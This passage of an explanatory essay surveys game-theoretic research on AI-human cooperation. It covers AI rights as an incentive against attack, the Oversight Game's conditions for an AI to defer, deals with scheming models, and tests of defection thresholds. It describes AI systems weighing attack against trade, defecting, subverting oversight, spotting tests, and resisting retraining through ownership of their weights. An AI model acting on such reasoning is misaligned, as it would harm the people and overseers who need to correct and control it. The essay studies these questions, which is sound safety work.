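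The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation becomes the better choice, but that holds only for very patient players. With a discount factor of *δ*, trade worth 3 a round forever has a present value of 3/(1 − *δ*), which is only 30 when *δ* is 0.9. For the present value to reach 5,000, *δ* must be at least 0.9994.

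The AI needs less patience if trade is frequent. With one exchange a day, it has to value a payoff a year away at 80% or more of the same payoff today. With one exchange a week, the minimum rises to 97%. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months would probably meet neither threshold.

Trade must also remain worthwhile as the AI improves. Salib and Goldstein argue that it can, even if the AI outperforms people at everything. They compare the AI to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in fees. A more capable AI has better uses for its time, so it may gain more by handing work to people, which would put it in one of the last two rows of the earlier table.

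The argument that an AI will go on gaining from cooperation fails if human workers use up a resource the AI is short of, such as energy. The AI would then gain more from running its own servers than from sharing electricity with less efficient humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no incentive to cooperate if it could attack without risk or had no use for human labour. They suggest barring AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and keeping some means of making an attack risky for the AI, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time.

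Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side will attack if it expects the other to. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,100, trading is the better choice only if a side is at least 91% sure that the other won't attack. If it is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights early, while people could still take what the AI produces, would help create this confidence.

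### Who would enforce an AI's rights?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a court makes anyone who breaks a contract pay. They describe the legal system as a "neutral third party", which is an arbiter, so their proposal does not show that mutual monitoring can work without one.

Some trades could survive without courts. Before contracts are added to the model, each exchange has the same payoffs as the earlier game between two monitors, so the threat of ending trade is enough to sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and both sides notice every breach. Salib and Goldstein discuss Robert Ellickson's finding that neighbours in small, close-knit communities settle disputes through informal norms. They doubt that this would work across a large, impersonal AI economy, but one developer, one overseer and one AI are a small group whose members deal with each other constantly.

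The AI would at first be weaker than the developer and the overseers. It can stop doing useful work if the developer cheats, but the developer can respond by retraining it. If the AI later becomes strong enough to ignore a court, the developer and the overseers may be the weaker parties.

Other proposals would change this balance. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for an AI to have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs. It argues that very capable AI systems would keep to such an agreement because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. But if the AI owned its weights, developers and evaluators might need its consent to retrain or test it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights with due process are compatible with shutting down a dangerous system. Overseers could then still stop the AI, but due process would require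 someone to hear the case.

### When can an AI's freedom do no harm?

A designer could try to arrange an AI's rewards so that it never gains at a human's expense, instead of offering it something in return for cooperating. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives conditions under which this works. In its model, at each step the AI either acts on its own or asks the human, and at the same time the human either trusts the AI or oversees it.

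| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | The AI's action goes ahead | The AI's action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The AI's action goes ahead | The human can approve the action, replace it or shut the AI down |

The human can't stop an AI that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an AI defer voluntarily.

The guarantee assumes that a single shared score tracks both players' incentives, so that whenever either player changes its own strategy, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. It also assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under both assumptions, if the AI gains 3 by acting instead of asking, the score rises by 3 and the human gains at least 3.

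An overseer may well benefit when the AI asks questions, because they reveal how it thinks. If each question gives the human information worth 5 that the shared score leaves out, an AI that raises the score by 3 by skipping a question leaves the human 2 worse off.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati did this in a gridworld, a small simulated map of squares. They trained an agent to reach a goal efficiently, then put lava across its route in three places. Both players lost 50 points if the agent entered lava and 0.1 points each time the agent asked or the human oversaw. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so its corrections were random safe moves. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training steps, and the players learned to ask and oversee on about 28% of moves.

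Another experiment tested language models on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The model playing the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Another model played the human, so the test shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that people would oversee as reliably.

An AI with other goals may not satisfy the assumptions. A developer can choose the reward it uses in training, but can't be sure what goals the AI will end up with. However, Overman and Bayati extend the guarantee to rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward stays within *κ* of the shared reward at every step, and the AI benefits by switching from asking to acting, the switch can harm the human by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *δ*).

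At a discount factor of 0.99, a *κ* of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 40, almost as bad as stepping in the lava, and a *κ* of 1 allows a loss of up to 400. A growing temptation to defect makes *κ* larger, so the guarantee weakens when an overseer would most need it. Overman and Bayati present the game as a remedy for people who trust an AI too much or can't keep up with its decisions. They leave the problem of AI systems that deliberately subvert oversight to other methods.

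### Can an AI check a promise?

A developer could also make cooperation more attractive by promising a later reward. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer a scheming model money or computing power for working in good faith or turning itself in. The article notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are, and if an AI has no stable goals, it's hard to know what would count as a reward.

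Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) considers deals in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and is paid afterwards if people can verify that it complied. A fixed term has a known last round, but the later payment gives the AI something to lose in that round. Suppose the first example in this section ends after eight rounds of growth, when the temptation is 8.6. A payment of 9.6 one round later is enough, because the AI values it at 0.9 × 9.6 = 8.6. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will pay, the promised payment has to be about 19, and at a 10% chance, about 96. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also makes the point that doubt raises the payment required, and treats credible commitment as a fundamental difficulty.

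An AI has good reason to doubt a developer's offer, because even a genuine one can look like another test. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and developers largely control what those systems see and believe. The draft takes up an idea from Lukas Finnveden, who argued for honesty towards AI systems in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. A company would publish a policy stating when it intends to tell its models the truth, so that it could still use deception in tests without discrediting every offer.

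The policy works only if the model believes the developer has adopted it. A signature from an outside organisation would help, but the developer would have chosen the data that taught the model whose signature to trust. A public history of kept promises might be more convincing, because faking it for every new model would take much more effort than lying about one offer. Such a history would also give the developer a reason to keep its promises, since breaking a promise to one model could make the next one refuse its offers.

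People have trouble checking the AI's promises too. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that researchers underrate this problem, and that the gains from trade may be small anyway. A developer can safely buy something it can test at once, such as details of a security flaw, but it can't tell whether an AI will keep a promise not to sabotage a three-year research project. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, among the things that might make such promises verifiable.

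### How to tell whether the incentives are holding

A count of violations can stay at zero until the round in which the AI defects. Researchers would learn more by measuring how large a gain it takes to make the AI defect. They could give successive models realistic work with opportunities to break a rule, vary the gain from breaking it, and record the gain at which each model usually defects. They would also need to estimate the largest gain available to each model in real use.

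Suppose a developer's spring model defects when the gain exceeds 6, and its best real opportunity to defect is worth 2. The autumn model defects when the gain exceeds 5, and its best opportunity is worth 4. Neither model has defected in real use, but the margin between the threshold and the best opportunity has shrunk from 4 to 1. If the developer saw this, it could restrict the next model's access before the margin disappeared.

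Researchers could also tell some agents which task will be their last. An AI that cooperates only to protect its future should defect more often in that task. If it behaves equally well whether or not it has been told, something else may be keeping it honest, which would make growing temptation less of a worry. But it may instead have recognised the test, so these comparisons need tasks that the model can't tell from real ones.

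A developer could test how much its promises add to the value of cooperation by tracking the offers its models will accept. It could make small, real offers, keep its word and publish the results. If later models that know this record accept less generous offers for the same work, they probably trust the developer more than earlier models did. If they still demand ten times what the work is worth to them, the promises aren't adding much.
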